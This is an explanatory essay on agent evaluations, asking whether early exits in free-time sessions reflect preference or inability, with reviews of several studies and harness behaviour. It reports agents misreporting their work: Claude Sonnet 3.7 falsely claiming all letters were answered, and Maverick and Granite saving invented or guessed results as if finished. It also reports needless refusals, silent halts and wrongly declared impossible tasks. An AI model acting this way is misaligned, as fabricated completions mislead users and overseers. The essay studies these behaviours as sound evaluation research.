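# When an AI agent stops early: telling inability from preference in agent evaluations

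## What does it mean to read a preference from an early exit?

A language model is a program that produces text in response to text. An AI agent is a language model that acts in steps. At each step it can call a tool, such as a command line or a web search, and see the result before it goes on. Researchers have begun to let such agents choose freely what to do, including whether to stop, and to treat what the agents do as evidence of what they prefer. Stopping is hard to interpret this way because an agent may stop when it cannot work the tools or when it wrongly takes the job to be finished, and neither has much to do with what it prefers.

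Suppose a researcher gives an agent a folder of forty letters from readers and a prompt saying that it may answer as many as it likes. The agent has four tools, which list the files, open a file, save a reply and end the session. The model can only write text, so it uses a tool by writing a short, strictly formatted request, known as a tool call. A second program, the harness, carries out the request and returns the result to the model. The model lists the files on the first turn, opens the first letter on the second and saves a reply on the third. It continues in this way until the tenth turn, when it ends the session with four letters answered. The researcher had set a turn cap, or maximum number of turns per session, of fifty. Any session that ends before such a limit, for any reason, is an early exit.

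*Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026), a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, points out that anyone who tests an agent tests the model and the harness together. The ten turns therefore depend on both. The same model might have produced only three turns in a harness that shut down at the first misplaced bracket. Anthropic notes elsewhere that some developers use scripts to keep their agents going.

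### Stated and revealed preferences

The simplest way to learn what a model prefers is to ask it. The answer is a stated preference, and giving it has no consequences. A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from a choice that does have consequences. The idea comes from economics. Guala recounts in *Preferences* (2019) that Paul Samuelson set out in 1938 to derive the theory of consumer demand from people's choices, without appealing to utility. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, applied the idea to 20 language models. In their main experiments, a model picked one of two tasks and then had to work on it. They required the work because what people say they would choose differs systematically from what they do choose, and the same may hold for AI systems.

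Leaving looks like a good candidate for a revealed preference because the choice has a real consequence, which is that the conversation ends. *The LLM Has Left The Chat* (Ensign, Sleight and Fish, 2025) tested three ways for chat models to leave: calling a tool, writing a set phrase, and answering an inserted question about whether they wanted to leave. On real conversations, the models left in 0.28% to 32% of cases, depending on the model and the method. The researchers put false positives for the inserted question at 22%. After adjusting for these, and for the distortion caused by earlier replies that other models had written, they estimated real rates of 0.06% to 7%. So even in plain chat, where models have little opportunity to misuse a tool, the rate of leaving depended heavily on how the researchers recorded it.

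Much of the interest in these measurements is practical. Wang and colleagues point out that a model that prefers some tasks may steer its users towards them or put less work into the others. When the model acts as an agent, its preferences may also clash with those of the person it works for. Unstable preferences can be exploited. If a system prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, an attacker can lead it through a series of trades, each acceptable by itself, that leaves it worse off. Ensign and colleagues give a reason to study leaving in particular. Nobody deliberately trains models to want to leave conversations, so the cases in which they do may show accidental effects of training for other goals.

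The other motive is welfare. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) assume that an individual is better off, other things being equal, when more of its preferences are satisfied. They leave open whether models have welfare and ask how it could be measured if they do. To measure preferences through behaviour, they also explicitly assume that what a model does reflects its preferences rather than, say, a trained tendency to please people.

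The word "leisure" comes up often in this research and has at least three meanings, including time that an agent spends however it chooses, as when a prompt tells it that it has free time, and doing nothing. Tagliabue and Dung let Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model, move around a virtual building full of letters. It spent a large share of its time in what they call "deliberate stillness", writing diary entries instead of opening more letters. An agent that ends a free-time session after two turns has turned down leisure in the first sense, but it may have taken it in the second.

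Wang and colleagues also use "leisure" for a category of questions. They had models write about anything they liked, used another model to infer what question might have prompted each piece, and then had models choose between these questions and ones people had asked on Quora. Nearly every model preferred the model-generated questions, such as one asking what is so special about fungi. Both questions in each choice called for an answer, so the result is about which subjects models prefer and has no bearing on whether a model likes to stop.

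### Four ways to stop early

The log of the imagined session contains ten turns, four replies and an exit. At least four different histories could have produced a log of about that length.

The first is a chosen stop, in which the agent would have ended the session even if all its tools worked and it understood its situation accurately. In 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 a tool for ending abusive conversations, and using it as intended is a chosen stop. The tool's instructions, which Ensign and colleagues list, allow it only as a last resort, after many attempts to redirect the user and an explicit warning, so an accidental exit is unlikely.

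In a blocked stop, the agent cannot carry out the next step, or the harness ends the session on an error. For example, an agent might leave a quotation mark out of every request to save a reply, causing the harness to shut down after the third malformed call. The agent never used the exit tool, but the session still appears as another short one in a table of session lengths. Tagliabue and Dung, discussing comparisons between models, mention the parallel case of an animal that fails a laboratory test because it physically cannot press the lever.

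A mistaken stop is one based on a false belief. "Belief" here need only mean that the agent writes and acts as if something were true. The same experimenters saw this with an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. In over 95% of test runs, it stopped exploring after five or six minutes and claimed that it had visited all the rooms and answered all the letters, when most of the eighty letters were still unread. The session continued, but the agent only repeated that it was waiting.

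Another kind of early exit is giving up after failure, where the agent decides to leave because its attempts have failed or it expects them to fail. Ensign and colleagues describe this happening in a chat. A user correctly points out an error by Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model. The model acknowledges the error, loses confidence in its ability to give accurate information, and leaves.

An evaluator can sort these cases by asking whether the agent would still have stopped at that point if its tools had worked and its beliefs had been correct. An agent that chose to stop would have, while one that was blocked or mistaken would not. An agent that gave up after failure usually would not have stopped either, because a working tool would have prevented the failure, but it did decide not to keep trying at poor odds.

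Philosophers of economics have long dealt with this problem in humans. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) repeats the example of Sam, who eats a full spoon of wasabi, believing it is avocado cream. Anyone who concludes that Sam likes wasabi by the spoonful will predict Sam's next meal badly. Guala describes two diners who both go to Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent prefers it to Pizza Vesuvio, while Tony prefers Vesuvio but thinks it is closed tonight. They make the same choice despite having opposite preferences, and two agents that both quit on turn ten can differ in the same way.

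This kind of test has been criticized in economics too. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) objects to correcting people's choices for error in order to find their true preferences. It argues that this practice assumes a rational agent hidden inside the person, whose orderly preferences would appear once the mistakes were gone. The objection is strong when the list of corrections is open-ended, because after enough of them it is hard to say whose choice is left. But the question about early exits requires correcting only a faulty tool and a false belief about, for instance, the number of letters. An experimenter can change both and run the session again without having to imagine a perfectly rational version of the model.

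### What competence does to the measurement

A lack of competence can cause an early exit that an observer attributes to the agent's preference, a problem statisticians call confounding. Competence here means the ability to do what the environment requires, such as forming valid tool calls and keeping track of the work so far.

If two agents like letters equally, each might have a 5% chance of a chosen stop on any turn. The first handles the tools perfectly, while the second also has a 20% chance per turn of a blocked or mistaken stop. Each percentage is an exit rate, the chance that a session still running ends on the next turn from that cause. Without a turn cap, the first agent lasts 20 turns on average (1 divided by 0.05) and the second lasts 4 (1 divided by 0.25). With a cap of ten turns, the averages are about 8.0 and 3.8. Someone who looked only at the averages would wrongly conclude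 that the second agent likes letters much less.

When a model is more competent at one activity than another, the difference biases comparisons of its preferences between them. Suppose an agent can leave either of two tasks when it likes, one that needs only writing and one that needs the command line. If it uses the command line badly, it will leave that task sooner, and the result will look like a preference for writing. Repeating the experiment makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias. The error can also go the other way, since an agent that cannot form a valid call to the exit tool will stay when it would otherwise have left.

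The same confounding can make differences in ability look like differences in preference across models. Wang and colleagues found that more capable models used more turns when given free time and tools. They also report that weaker models, such as Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek V3, often got confused by the tools and quit early. Preference may well explain some of the trend, but a trend in the same direction would appear even if all 20 models had identical preferences, as long as the weaker ones had more trouble with the tools.

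Ordinary ability tests have some protection against broken tools and tasks. Anthropic advises test builders to write a working solution for every task, to prove that it is solvable, and warns that when a frontier model fails every one of many attempts, the task is usually broken. A free-choice session has no right answer, so when a broken tool cuts one short, the result looks like valid data instead of a string of failures.

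### Is a confused exit a preference too?

The distinction between a chosen exit and a confused one faces a serious objection. Wang and colleagues define a preference as a disposition to choose one thing over another, precisely to avoid questions about what, if anything, a model feels. An agent that quits whenever its save command fails also has a disposition, perhaps a very stable one that recurs in every run. If preferences are only patterns in choices, which is how Beck summarises revealed preference theory, then the distinction seems to come from everyday psychology, and there is no further fact about whether the agent "really" prefers to stop.

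The reply leaves out the circumstances. Guala describes a disposition as a system A doing B in circumstances C. Salt, for example, has a disposition to dissolve in water, which is different from a disposition to dissolve in any circumstances. Similarly, the confused agent has a disposition to stop when its save command fails. Calling this a preference for stopping over answering letters drops that condition, and without it we can't predict when the agent will stop.

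We measure preferences to make those predictions. Tony's preference for Pizza Vesuvio explains where he usually eats, and together with his other preferences it lets us predict that he would change his habits if Vesuvio charged five dollars more for his favourite pizza. A researcher who thinks the agent dislikes letters will expect short sessions in another harness too, and may advise a company to give the letters to a different model, or to spare this one the work for its welfare. That prediction turns out to be wrong when an engineer repairs the save command and the agent answers all forty letters.

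Even Thoma (2020), who defends the behavioural view in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, argues that preferences can remain patterns of choice only if the theorist accepts a few assumptions about what options the agent thinks it has. These assumptions are enough to account for the mistaken stop. An agent that believes every letter has been answered is not choosing between reading and stopping, because as far as it can tell there is nothing left to read. Beck doubts that the assumptions can stay so limited, because deciding which features of an option belong in its description requires knowing what motivates the agent. This disagreement matters little for early exits, since both views require knowing what the agent took its options to be. We cannot infer this from session length, which is one reason behaviour alone often cannot settle whether an early exit reflects a preference.

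We can keep the dispositional definition and still distinguish preference from inability or false belief. A preference for stopping is a disposition to stop that remains when the agent's tools work and its beliefs are correct. This definition makes no claim about experience, and experiments could in principle check everything it requires.

The cruder reading still works for prediction if a company will only ever run the model in the harness that confuses it, since exits caused by confusion will predict its behaviour there as well as a preference would. But it would suggest the wrong remedy, because the model would stop just as early on a more agreeable task with the same faulty save command.

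## What did models do when given free time and tools?

Wang and colleagues saw the early exits in weaker models in a part of their study that did not force a choice between tasks. They gave each of 20 models 20 sessions of free time, 400 in all. Every session began in a fresh container, an isolated virtual computer that ran Ubuntu Linux and held no files. The agent had a command line, a web search, a tool for fetching web pages and a tool called "done", which ended the session. A session could last at most ten turns.

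The prompt began, "You have some free time. Do whatever you'd like", and let the model choose the topic, style and length. After mentioning the terminal and the web, it added that the model could "signal when you're done if you'd like". This wording doesn't favour a long session over a short one. But because the exit tool is called "done", an agent that draws a fractal in four turns and then calls it may only be reporting that the drawing is finished. The agent chose to stop, but that is weak evidence that it dislikes free time.

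According to one appendix of the paper, the agents received the same prompt as models in a companion experiment without tools, a prompt that began "Write about anything you want". The methods section and the list of prompts both give the free-time wording instead, so the appendix is probably mistaken. If it were right, short sessions would mean even less, because an agent told to write something can reasonably stop once it has done so.

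In the companion experiment, the models wrote very similar essays. A model that labelled the 400 essays called 84% of them "contemplative", and memory and attention were the most common subjects. Once the models had tools, they chose different activities. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw the Mandelbrot set, a fractal, or program Conway's Game of Life, a simulation on a grid. GPT 5.4 read astronomy news.

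Wang and colleagues sorted the sessions into mathematical visualization, creative writing, research synthesis, exploratory web research and "other". Most sessions under "other" contained substantial errors because the model was struggling with the tools. Weaker models did more exploratory web research, which, unlike research synthesis, has no apparent purpose. Trouble with the tools may explain some of these sessions too, since a model that searches for something, fails to open the page and then searches for something else would look aimless.

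### More capable models did more

Wang and colleagues measured capability with the Intelligence Index, a combined benchmark score from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Scores ranged from 12 for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, to 57 for GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. DeepSeek V3 scored 16. Models with higher scores tended to take more turns per session (correlation r = 0.66) and make more tool calls (r = 0.65). The score accounts for about 44% of the variation between models in turns per session.

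More capable models also covered more topics per session (r = 0.56). These three correlations are close to a single finding, because anything that shortens a session lowers all three measures. An agent that leaves after two turns has little opportunity to make many tool calls or cover many topics.

The researchers repeated the analysis with six other measures of capability. The table gives the correlations for these measures and for the length of the essays that models wrote in the experiment without tools.

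| Measure of capability | Turns per session | Tool calls per session | Length of free essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| Artificial Analysis Coding Index | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| LMArena (votes by users) | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| LMArena, adjusted for style | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index (16 models) | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.37 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions, 15 models) | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.39 |
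| Release date | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.30 |

The trend in session length doesn't depend on how one firm computes its score. The table doesn't show which part of capability keeps a session going, but skill with tools is an obvious candidate. The Intelligence Index partly measures that skill. When Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 4.1 in June, it replaced older tests of command-line work and tool use that were already in the index, and VentureBeat reported that version 4.0 gave a quarter of the weight to a category called "Agents". Wang and colleagues don't name the version they used. If they used one of these, part of their result is that models which do well on tests of tool use also use tools more.

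GPQA Diamond scores have the same correlation with session length as Intelligence Index scores, even though GPQA requires no tools. This result can't separate tool skill from skill at science questions, because the two benchmarks rank the tested models almost identically (their rank correlation is 0.97). It would count against tool skill as the explanation if some of these models were good at science questions but bad with tools.

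The last column is more suggestive. Writing an essay takes no skill with tools, and the link with capability is weaker there on every measure, as one would expect if tool skill drove part of the trend in the sessions. This is far from proof, because an essay is a single reply and involves no repeated decision to continue. With only 20 models, the gap between 0.66 and 0.43 could also be due to chance.

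The comparison is further complicated because the six lowest-scoring models all ran without reasoning, the step in which a model writes out its thoughts before it answers. Models without reasoning were also limited to 4,096 tokens (pieces of words) per output, compared with 16,384 for reasoning models. Wang and colleagues report that no reasoning model had an output cut short by its limit, but they don't say whether any model without reasoning did. A weak model that tried to write a long program in one tool call might have lost the end of it.

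The number of tool calls also reflects habit. *AgentHabit* (2026) reports that on everyday tasks, GPT and Gemma models often finish without running any code, while Claude and Qwen models often run code both before and after they deliver a first result. A model that makes few tool calls may therefore be able to use the tools but tend not to.

Sessions were capped at ten turns, and stronger models more often used all ten instead of calling "done". We can't tell how much longer those models would have continued, so one that would have left on turn 11 looks the same as one that would have gone on for hours. Much of the visible variation in session length therefore has to come from models that left earlier. These were more often weaker models, whose exits are the hardest to interpret.

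### What the logs recorded

Wang and colleagues collected a lot of information that bears on why a session ended. Some of it came from the logs, which showed the number of turns, which tools the agent used, how many commands it ran, what share of them failed, and which files it created. The logs also recorded an exit reason, which could only be the "done" tool or the turn limit.

For the rest, the researchers turned each log into a transcript with every tool call and its result, and gave it to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which summarized it and rated the gap between what the agent had said it would do and what it achieved as none, minor or major. Sonnet also noted whether the agent seemed confused by the tools, rated how complex and coherent the session was, and listed the goal, action and outcome of every turn.

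Suppose an agent says it plans to read about octopuses. It makes two search requests in the wrong format, and both return errors. On the third turn it writes that it has enjoyed the free time and calls "done". Its exit reason is the same as that of an agent that found an article, read it and left satisfied. The failure rate doesn't show the difference either, because it covers only command-line commands and this agent ran none. The rating for the gap between intention and outcome should reveal the problem, as should the note on tool confusion.

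Both depend on the judgement of Sonnet 4.5, one of the 20 models in the study. The researchers checked how far 20 models agreed when labelling questions for the forced-choice experiments, but they report no such check for the session labels. A high failure rate is also ambiguous by itself. In a new container, a competent agent may well try a program that isn't installed, see the error and install it, so what matters is whether the agent recovers.

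The two exit reasons also don't cover a model that answers in plain text without calling a tool, and the paper doesn't explain what the harness did then. If it ended the session, an agent that forgot the required format would have produced a short session without ever calling "done". If it counted the turn and continued, a confused agent could have used up its ten turns and looked absorbed. By contrast, UK AISI's *ReAct Agent*, the documentation for an agent in the evaluation software of Britain's AI Security Institute, explains that a model that stops calling tools is encouraged to continue, or to submit its work if it believes it has finished.

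### Two readings of the short sessions

Wang and colleagues mention the confusion and early exits of Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek V3 together but don't say that one caused the other, so two explanations are possible.

One explanation is that these models preferred to stop. For this to be right, their tools must have worked well enough for whatever they wanted to do, they must have understood that they had turns left, and they would have to leave about as early in a harness that they found easy to use. Many of their short sessions should then have few errors, outcomes close to what the models planned, and a call to "done" after some success.

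The competing explanation is that the models stopped because they had trouble with the tools. To establish this, evaluators would have to show that errors came before the exits in the same sessions, and that removing the source of the errors made sessions longer. Showing that the same models were confused and had short sessions isn't enough. Confusion can also make a session long, as when an agent repeats a failing command until it reaches the cap.

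There is independent evidence that Llama 3.1 8B has trouble with tools. Meta warns in its developer documentation, *Llama 3.1*, that the 8B version "can not reliably maintain a conversation alongside tool calling definitions". It recommends the larger versions for applications that combine the two, and offers the 8B version only for tool calls without worked examples. A free-time session is close to the case Meta advises against, because the model must keep track of several turns while the descriptions of four tools remain in its context.

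The evidence on DeepSeek V3 is less direct. DeepSeek's developer guide, *Function Calling*, once carried a warning that tool calls by its chat model were unstable and could result in loops or empty responses. In March 2025 DeepSeek released an updated model, V3-0324, and advertised "smarter tool-use capabilities". GitHub (2025) also listed more accurate tool calls among the improvements. Wang and colleagues don't say which version of V3 they ran. The two faults would also affect session length differently, since loops would prolong a session while an empty response might end it.

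A session could also be short because the agent was waiting for someone to give it work. In about a third of the open-ended runs in *Read and Ignore* (2026), a study of agents in simulated public services, the agent said it needed an instruction.

Trouble with the tools is the better-supported explanation for Llama 3.1 8B and a plausible one for DeepSeek V3. Neither case is much evidence about the models in the middle of the range, which also contribute to the correlation. The logs should allow a first check of whether errors came before the exits and whether the trend remains without the sessions marked as confused. The published correlations are not adjusted for errors or confusion.

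Wang and colleagues say in an appendix that they do not claim any of their capability measures causes the trends. They are less careful in the results, where they take longer sessions and capable models' avoidance of tedious tasks to show that such models "actively seek out and invest greater effort into other tasks". That describes motivation, but greater skill would produce the same numbers.

The researchers list the ten-turn cap and the small set of tools as limitations, and say that a longer session or more tools might lead to different choices. They also list the English-only materials, the difficulty of measuring effort and the chance that models know they are in a test, but not differences in the ability to use tools. They describe the confusion in both the results and an appendix, but they treat it as something weaker models do in their free time, never as something that distorts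 the measurement of how those models would like to spend it.

### A loop without an exit

An experimenter can prevent early exits by giving the agent no way to leave. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, did this with six models: Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. Szeider ran each model three times, for exactly ten cycles per run, and told it in the prompt that it had no external task and could do what it wanted. After each response, the harness restarted the agent with its full history, and the response served as a private note for the next cycle. The agent could store and retrieve memories and message a human operator, who replied briefly. It could not browse the web or run code.

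The agents kept busy in all 18 runs. They set themselves projects in seven, ran experiments on their own behaviour in four, and explored philosophical questions about what they were in the other seven. One o3 agent started with ant colonies and, over ten cycles, designed a new search algorithm in which simulated ants mark bad routes as well as good ones. It wrote a program to test the idea and found four bugs by reasoning through the code, all without reading or running anything. GPT-5 and o3 always chose projects, Opus 4.1 always chose philosophy, and Grok 4 did something different in each run.

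These runs are evidence of what models do with time they have to fill and how consistent they are, but they contain almost no evidence about stopping. The loop has "no termination condition", according to the lecture slides *What Do LLMs Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2026), so an agent that would have stopped after the third cycle still appears in the data with ten. It could have written almost nothing from then on, but the published figures are totals for whole runs and wouldn't show that decline. The prompt also discouraged idleness by describing the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and saying that it "must proactively choose what to explore", so an agent that kept busy may have been following instructions.

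Szeider notes that no agent asked for more capabilities or wrote negatively about the limits of its tools or its existence in cycles. This is weak evidence that the agents wanted to continue, since nobody had offered them an alternative. All six models were among the most capable available at the time, and the tools were simple, so we can't tell from the experiment whether a model like Llama 3.1 8B would have filled ten cycles.

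Even when all runs are the same length, differences in competence can affect how much an agent does. Grok 4 used its memory tools an average of 16 times per run, compared with 38.7 for Opus 4.1, and stored about a tenth as much text as GPT-5. It may have had little interest in keeping notes, or it may have had trouble using the tools. AI Village, a project that lets agents from several companies work on their own computers in public, retired Grok 4 because it "couldn't figure out our function calls". But Grok 4 completed all three of its runs for Szeider, so its difficulties in the Village may have had more to do with that harness than with tools in general.

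## What ends a session when the agent has not chosen to stop?

The same badly formatted tool call can end a session on its first turn or keep it running to the turn cap, depending on the harness. Some harnesses end the session, some prompt the model to continue, and others return an error message so that the model can try again.

### Tool calls that arrive as plain text

After every reply, the harness either continues the session or ends it. The simplest rule is to continue as long as the reply contains a tool call, because a model that has finished its work usually answers in plain text. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, a guide for developers who build on Claude, includes a short sample loop that follows this rule. The loop runs any tools the model has requested and returns every other reply as the final response.

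Under this rule, a badly formatted tool call may not count as a tool call. The invented log below is from an agent that has just received the folder of forty letters.

| Entry in the invented log | Content |
|---|---|
| Text of the reply on turn 1 | I'll start with the first letter. `{"name": "open_file", "input": {"path": "letters/01.txt"}` |
| Tool calls found | 0 |
| Action by the harness | Return the reply as the final answer and close the session |
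| Number of turns | 1 |
| Errors | 0 |
| Entry in the researcher's spreadsheet | Ended early |

The agent's request lacks its closing brace, so the harness can't parse it and treats the whole reply as text. Because text is an acceptable reply, the harness records no error. Anyone who reads the reply can see that the agent was trying to open a letter, but the spreadsheet shows only a one-turn session without errors. It would show the same if the agent had read the prompt and declined.

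By default, agents in Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, have a tool for submitting an answer, and Inspect reminds the model to continue if it replies without calling a tool. If the researcher switches off the submission tool, the first reply without a tool call ends the session, according to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.agent*. UK AISI describes the missing call as "typically an oversight" and mentions models that write that they will call a tool and then don't.

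Reminding the model prevents many blocked stops, but the default reminder isn't neutral enough for a study of preferences. It begins "Please proceed to the next step", so an agent that has just written that it would rather stop receives an instruction to continue. Researchers can replace the reminder, and a message that gave equal weight to stopping and continuing would suit a free-time session better.

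Returning an error can instead lengthen a session. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (Roig, 2025) describes a harness that answered each invalid call with a request for better-formatted JSON, up to a cap of 20 turns. In one trial, IBM's Granite 4 Small had to create a folder and two files. It left the closing brace off its first call, and its next 19 attempts also failed. It repeated the mistake, altered characters that were already correct, and eventually tried a different tool, again without the brace. This is the same mistake as in the invented log, but here the session ran to the cap.

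Meta's Llama 4 Maverick tended to request several tools at once. The harness allowed only one per turn, but a software patch had accidentally deleted the instruction saying so. Maverick hit the resulting error in the vast majority of its trials, then usually adapted within a few turns. It completed the folder task in all 30 trials. If the harness had closed the session on the first invalid request, Maverick would have looked as if it nearly always wanted to leave immediately.

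### Replies and sessions cut short

If a model reaches the length limit for a single reply partway through a tool call, the harness receives an incomplete request. Anthropic advises developers to check why each reply ended and, if it was cut off this way, to retry with a higher limit. A loop that checks only for tool calls can treat the fragment as a final answer. According to Featherless' *API Reference*, its software library for running such loops records why a reply ended so that truncation doesn't end up "silently passing as success". Long programs are the most likely to be cut off, so the limit can end sessions in which the agent is attempting more ambitious work.

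Anthropic reports that Claude occasionally returns two or three tokens with no content, typically after a tool result, and that this reply is labeled as a normal finished turn. The harness can cause this by adding a line of text after every tool result. The history then shows the user speaking each time, and Claude follows the pattern by ending its turn. The log records a normal finish, even though the formatting of the conversation caused it.

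A simple loop can also treat two other replies as final. When Claude uses tools that run on Anthropic's own servers, such as web search, the server pauses after ten iterations by default, and the harness has to send the unfinished turn back for Claude to continue. A safety classifier can also withhold a reply, which the harness receives as a normal response instead of an error. If an agent picked a sensitive subject in a free-time session, the session could end this way even though the agent had not decided to stop.

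A model's context can also hold only a limited amount of text. Inspect's standard agent ends the session by default when the context is full, while a more elaborate agent in the same software condenses the history and continues. Agents that read long documents fill their context sooner, so under the standard agent's default, the agent that reads the most may leave the shortest record.

Other limits apply to the session as a whole. UK AISI's *Setting Limits* calls reaching one of them an "early exit" and doesn't treat it as an error. A turn is one reply from the model, but a message limit also counts the prompts and every tool result, so the same limit can allow different numbers of turns. With a limit of 30 messages, two of which are the standing instructions and the task, an agent that makes one tool call per turn has 14 turns, while an agent that makes three has only 7. If a researcher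 compared them by number of turns, the second agent would seem to lose interest twice as fast, even though both had reached the same limit.

A bug in the harness can also end a session. UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026) lists a fix, released on October 31, for a bug that let a limit reached inside certain tools end the entire session. Inspect's logs record software package versions, so researchers can check whether an older experiment could have had this problem.

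### Failures inside the agent

Even when the harness works well, an agent may stop because it has failed or thinks it has succeeded. Roig read 900 traces, which are complete records of what an agent wrote and what its tools returned, from Granite 4 Small, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3.1. Each model ran each of ten scenarios 30 times. The agents had to create files, copy lines out of long texts, and analyse tables and databases.

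Roig found four recurrent types of failure. Agents acted on guesses about things they could have looked up, such as a column name. They replaced missing items with similar ones, such as another company's figures. Irrelevant tables distracted them. Under load, they produced malformed calls and endlessly repeated text. Guesses and substitutions often lead to mistaken stops, because the agent submits a wrong answer and treats the job as finished. A breakdown under load is more likely to block the agent or keep it in a loop until it reaches the cap.

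Size alone did not predict which models were robust. Maverick has 400 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and Granite has 32 billion. Maverick scored higher on the full benchmark, 74.6% to 58.5%, but in a scenario with four data files and six questions it succeeded in only 2 of 30 trials, and Granite succeeded in 1. DeepSeek V3.1 succeeded in 20. Three models are a small sample, and all of them ran without reasoning. DeepSeek V3.1 and the older DeepSeek V3 make a more convincing comparison. They have the same architecture, but V3.1 scored 92.2% on the benchmark and V3 scored 59.4%. Roig attributes the difference to additional training for work as an agent.

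That result makes it more plausible that DeepSeek V3's early exits in Wang and colleagues' free-time sessions came from trouble with the tools. Roig adds that models with high scores on the Intelligence Index often do worse than expected on these practical tasks. Adjusting session lengths for the index would therefore not correct for some differences in tool skill.

Roig read the traces by hand, after earlier attempts to analyze them with AI models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, had produced plausible patterns that did not always hold up. Wang and colleagues used Sonnet 4.5 to label confusion, so some of those labels would be worth checking by hand, although their sessions were shorter than the ones Roig read.

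Several of Roig's agents ran into repeated errors and then ended their sessions as though they had finished the work. In one trial, Maverick couldn't get its Python code to save some customer statistics, so it proposed "a hypothetical example" with 100 customers and an average age of 35.5, and saved that instead. After several of its programs failed, Granite ran one that only printed a greeting. This worked, which showed that Python was fine, but Granite then abandoned Python and saved a guess. Both agents gave up on their method after it failed, and their final records look like completed tasks.

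### Tasks that seem impossible

In another scenario, Granite had to use a database to find the revenue from one product category. It failed in 11 of 30 trials. In four of those, it displayed the database's structure, concluded that a table it needed was missing, saved an empty result and reported that it could not calculate the figure. These stops were mistaken, because the table was in the list it had just displayed. In a simpler database scenario, Granite's success rose from 13 of 30 trials to 30 of 30 when the prompt told it to examine the structure first.

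An agent that declares a task impossible may be right. In *AGENTABSTAIN*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how well 17 models recognize when to hold back, using 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. Each pair had a sound task and a version with one change that should make an agent hold back and say so, such as a missing detail, two contradictory records, or a tool that fails. On average, the models passed 80.6% of the sound tasks but held back properly on only 59.1% of the altered ones. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs. Each model attempted each task once, and another model judged the answers, so small differences between models mean little.

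Some problems emerged only while the agent was working. In 74% of the cases where an agent failed to hold back from a task with such a problem, the problem had already appeared in a tool result. An error message in the log therefore doesn't show that the agent took the error into account.

The models also responded differently to a broken tool. Among task pairs whose working version the model had solved, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 always announced that they were stopping when a crucial tool failed, while DeepSeek V3.2 did so in 31% of cases. The same fault can therefore lead one agent to stop and another to continue.

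Agents can also refuse work they could do. When an agent fails a sound task, it may have refused needlessly, or it may have tried and never completed the required action. The published averages don't separate these two cases. If all such failures were needless refusals, and nine out of ten tasks in an environment were sound, about three quarters of the refusals there would be mistaken. This is an upper bound, but it shows why an agent's statement that it has nothing left to try needs checking against the environment.

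In 17.8% of runs on altered tasks, the agent took no critical action but didn't say that it was holding back. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, the figure was 37.6%. Liu and colleagues count these silent halts as failures because the user learns nothing from them. A researcher can't tell from them why the session ended either, since the agent could have been blocked, mistaken, discouraged or unwilling.

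Some agents stop because they have asked a question and expect an answer. Liu and colleagues accept a request for clarification as a correct response to an ambiguous task, and it often is when a user is present. In a free-time session, there may be nobody to reply, and a simple loop ends the session as soon as the agent asks. The stop is mistaken if the agent would have continued had it known that no instruction was coming.

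### What the exit reason leaves out

A call to "done" shows only that the agent was able to call that tool. The agent may have wanted to stop, but it may also have wrongly believed that it had answered all forty letters, or given up after every attempt to save a reply failed. To find out which, a researcher needs the tool results from earlier turns and the state of the folder.

Ordinary logs already contain much of this information. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log* lists fields for the error or limit that ended a session, the number of turns, the full conversation and any replies from a substitute model. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.model* describes fields for why each reply ended, which tools the model called and which of those calls failed. The table uses Inspect's field names where they exist.

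| Recorded exit reason | Kinds of early exit it can hide | Log field that would tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| Agent called "done" or submitted an answer | Chosen stop, mistaken stop, giving up after failure | `error` on earlier tool results, and the final state of the files compared with the agent's last message |
| Reply without a tool call | Blocked stop from a malformed call, mistaken stop while waiting for an instruction, chosen stop put into words | `tool_calls` and the full text of the last reply |
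| Empty reply | Blocked stop caused by the format of the conversation, chosen stop, mistaken stop | `messages`, especially any text the harness added after tool results |
| Reply reached its length cap | Blocked stop, often in the middle of a tool call | `stop_reason` with the value `max_tokens` |
| Context full | Blocked stop in a session the agent might have continued | `stop_reason` with the value `model_length`, and the log message about termination |
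| Provider withheld the reply | Blocked stop that looks like a refusal by the agent | `stop_reason` with the value `content_filter`, and `stop_details` |
| Software or interface error | Blocked stop | `error` and `error_retries` |
| Message, token or cost limit | Blocked stop before the turn cap, after either productive work or a loop of failed calls | `limit`, `turn_count` and `error` on tool results |

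## How did confusion affect the results of the four-room experiment?

An agent can also stop early while its session keeps running. Tagliabue and Dung gave the Claude models in their virtual building no way to end a session, so an agent that had stopped reading letters usually stayed there until time ran out. They looked at which room each agent entered first and how many letters it read in each room. Confusion could easily make the letter counts look like a weak preference, but it had much less chance to affect which room an agent entered first.

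### Eighty letters and some coins

To find each model's interests, the researchers asked it 300 times what it would like to talk about. They filled one room with letters on the themes that came up most often, such as consciousness for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. The other rooms contained coding problems, repetitive tasks such as making lists, and criticism that belittled the model. Each room held 20 letters. The researchers shuffled the themes between rooms for every session, so a model that always went to Room 1 would not appear to favour a theme.

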